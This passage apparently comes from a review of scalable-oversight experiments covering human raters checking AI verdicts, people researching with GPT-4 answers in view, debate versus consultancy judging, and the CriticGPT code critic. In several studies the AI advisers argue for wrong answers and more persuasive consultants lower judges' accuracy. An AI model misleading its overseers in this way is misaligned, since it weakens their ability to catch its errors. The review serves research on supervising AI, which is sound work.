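In a later wave, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy, well above the 75.1% for single raters in the first wave. Evidence no longer improved accuracy. On the unsure sentences, raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004). Unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen by nearly seven points since the second wave, a larger gain than evidence had produced in that wave.

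Routing still worked. With majority votes, its overall accuracy was 90.4% when raters had no help and 90.7% when they had evidence, a difference of about six sentences out of 1,918.

Several things could explain the raters' improvement. Some had done the task before and may have learned how to search or how to apply the definition of "accurate". They also seem to have slowed down, from 25.2 ratings per hour to 13.0, or from about 2.4 minutes per rating to 4.6. The mix of people may also have changed, since those who return to a tedious task are probably more motivated or better at it than those who don't.

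The effects of practice, self-selection and working time on accuracy can't be separated because all three changed together. Returning raters had more practice and had chosen to return, and either could have led them to work more slowly. Nobody randomly assigned raters more practice or more time, so the returning raters' higher accuracy isn't evidence that a longer time budget would have produced it.

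The slowdown itself is uncertain. The 13.0 figure averages four groups, three of which had AI output to read, so it isn't the unaided raters' pace. The first wave's pace is also unclear. The researchers recruited for 800 hours of rating and collected about 10,200 ratings, which would be about 13 an hour if people had worked all those hours.

Luck may also explain part of the change. If the second wave overstated the benefit of evidence by chance, a new comparison would probably show a smaller benefit even with identical raters. Either way, a project can't assume that an assistant that helps new raters will still help them once they are experienced.

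### Twenty minutes of research with an AI answer in view

Raters in the DeepMind experiments spent a few minutes on each sentence, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much longer in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants could have known the answers already.

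For each question, participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI, and gave a final judgment. Participants were paid $17.50 per question.

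Participants each did about 16 hours of research. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the research list were right 73% of the time. Accepting every AI answer would have been right 75% of the time.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and a person who confirms a few of them may trust the conclusion too. In the paper's Lojban example, a reader could check the AI's translation of several ordinary words without checking the word that determines the answer.

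The rise in confidence doesn't prove that the AI's answer caused the mistakes, because websites may also mislead non-experts on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. Participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value.

Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same AI answers may have made people's scores more similar by raising the lowest and lowering the highest. However, the researchers recruited these ten separately instead of assigning them at random, and ten people are too few to confirm this.

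Paying participants for correct answers didn't clearly improve accuracy. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for nearly every correct answer, and they scored 75% with the research list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions were likely to help, so a better list might have produced a better result. In this experiment, raters with an AI answer were no more accurate than the AI alone or the small group who researched without an AI answer.

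### A chat assistant on exam questions and timed reading

The results of an earlier experiment were much more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an Anthropic model while answering four-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about the long QuALITY stories, with a five-minute limit.

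| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People helped by the AI scored higher than unaided people or the AI alone, but did not beat the experts. For the stories, the "experts" were ordinary readers with no time limit. The figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but left out one who scored 84% alone on the exam questions and another who scored 89% on the stories, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the AI. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real raters can't do.

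The assistant made people overconfident on the exam questions. When the weighted vote's confidence was at its maximum of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims that they could not check.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found a simpler explanation for some of the success. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the others. On exam questions, they were less likely to be right after more than one exchange with the AI, which suggests that cross-examining it wasn't the main source of the gain.

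A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 57%, like the unaided participants. Suppose the AI is also right on 57% of questions, as it was with the simplest prompt, and its errors are unrelated to what the person knows. A person who copies the AI's answer whenever they don't know their own would then score 75% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57), about what people with the AI achieved, without any skill in judging its arguments. The finding about long conversations is weaker evidence, because people probably talked longer about harder questions. Copying also explains the results of the reading task less well.

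Recchia and colleagues ran another experiment to test what happens when people have little knowledge to contribute. Each of 192 people from Prolific discussed four specialist questions with an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Bowman and colleagues' result seems to depend on people knowing things that the AI doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

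Half of the 192 participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate than the others on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Judges and debaters

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. This is meant to help the judge reject false claims, because each debater can expose the other's. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a single round of arguments under short time limits, but the people writing the arguments couldn't respond to each other.

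*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed several rounds of debate. The 19 participants, including 12 members of a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters had read a QuALITY story and could show the judge short verified quotations from it. The judge couldn't read the story, but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

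The scoring encouraged judges to weigh accuracy against time. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Moving from 80% to 90% confidence in the right answer gained 0.17 points, slightly more than the 0.15-point penalty for three more rounds.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which they questioned one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, judges had stopped after one round or straight after changing their mind, before a debater could respond. When GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and the researchers found no difference between the two.

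Judges were clearly more accurate with debate than unaided, since they started close to an even guess, but they fell short of the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't establish whether judges would have beaten the AI alone, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less trustworthy than an AI that gives its own best answer and is usually right.

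Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, while more capable consultants persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. Because this result compares two kinds of help, it doesn't establish that people judging a debate are more accurate than the best available AI, or as accurate as an expert. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had outperformed showing the judges a modern AI's own answer and argument.

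### An AI critic for code

OpenAI tested a one-sided form of help, in which an AI lists possible faults in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to comment on programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors created gold labels by adding subtle bugs to the programs and describing each one. They tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

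Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the added bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also very hard to find.

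Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer that didn't exist. The experiment doesn't show that contractors using CriticGPT matched experts, and the researchers say that some people could surely outperform the models.

The contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted them or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed could easily stay missed. DeepMind's routing has a similar limitation, because people correct some of the verdicts the AI is unsure about but never see its confident mistakes.

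The experiment scored written reviews rather than labels. A rater comparing two programs also has to decide which faults matter more, and a false alarm about the better program could lead them to choose the worse one. If the critic supplied a test that makes the program fail, raters could run it themselves, much as a quotation let DeepMind's raters check a claim without relying on the AI's judgment.
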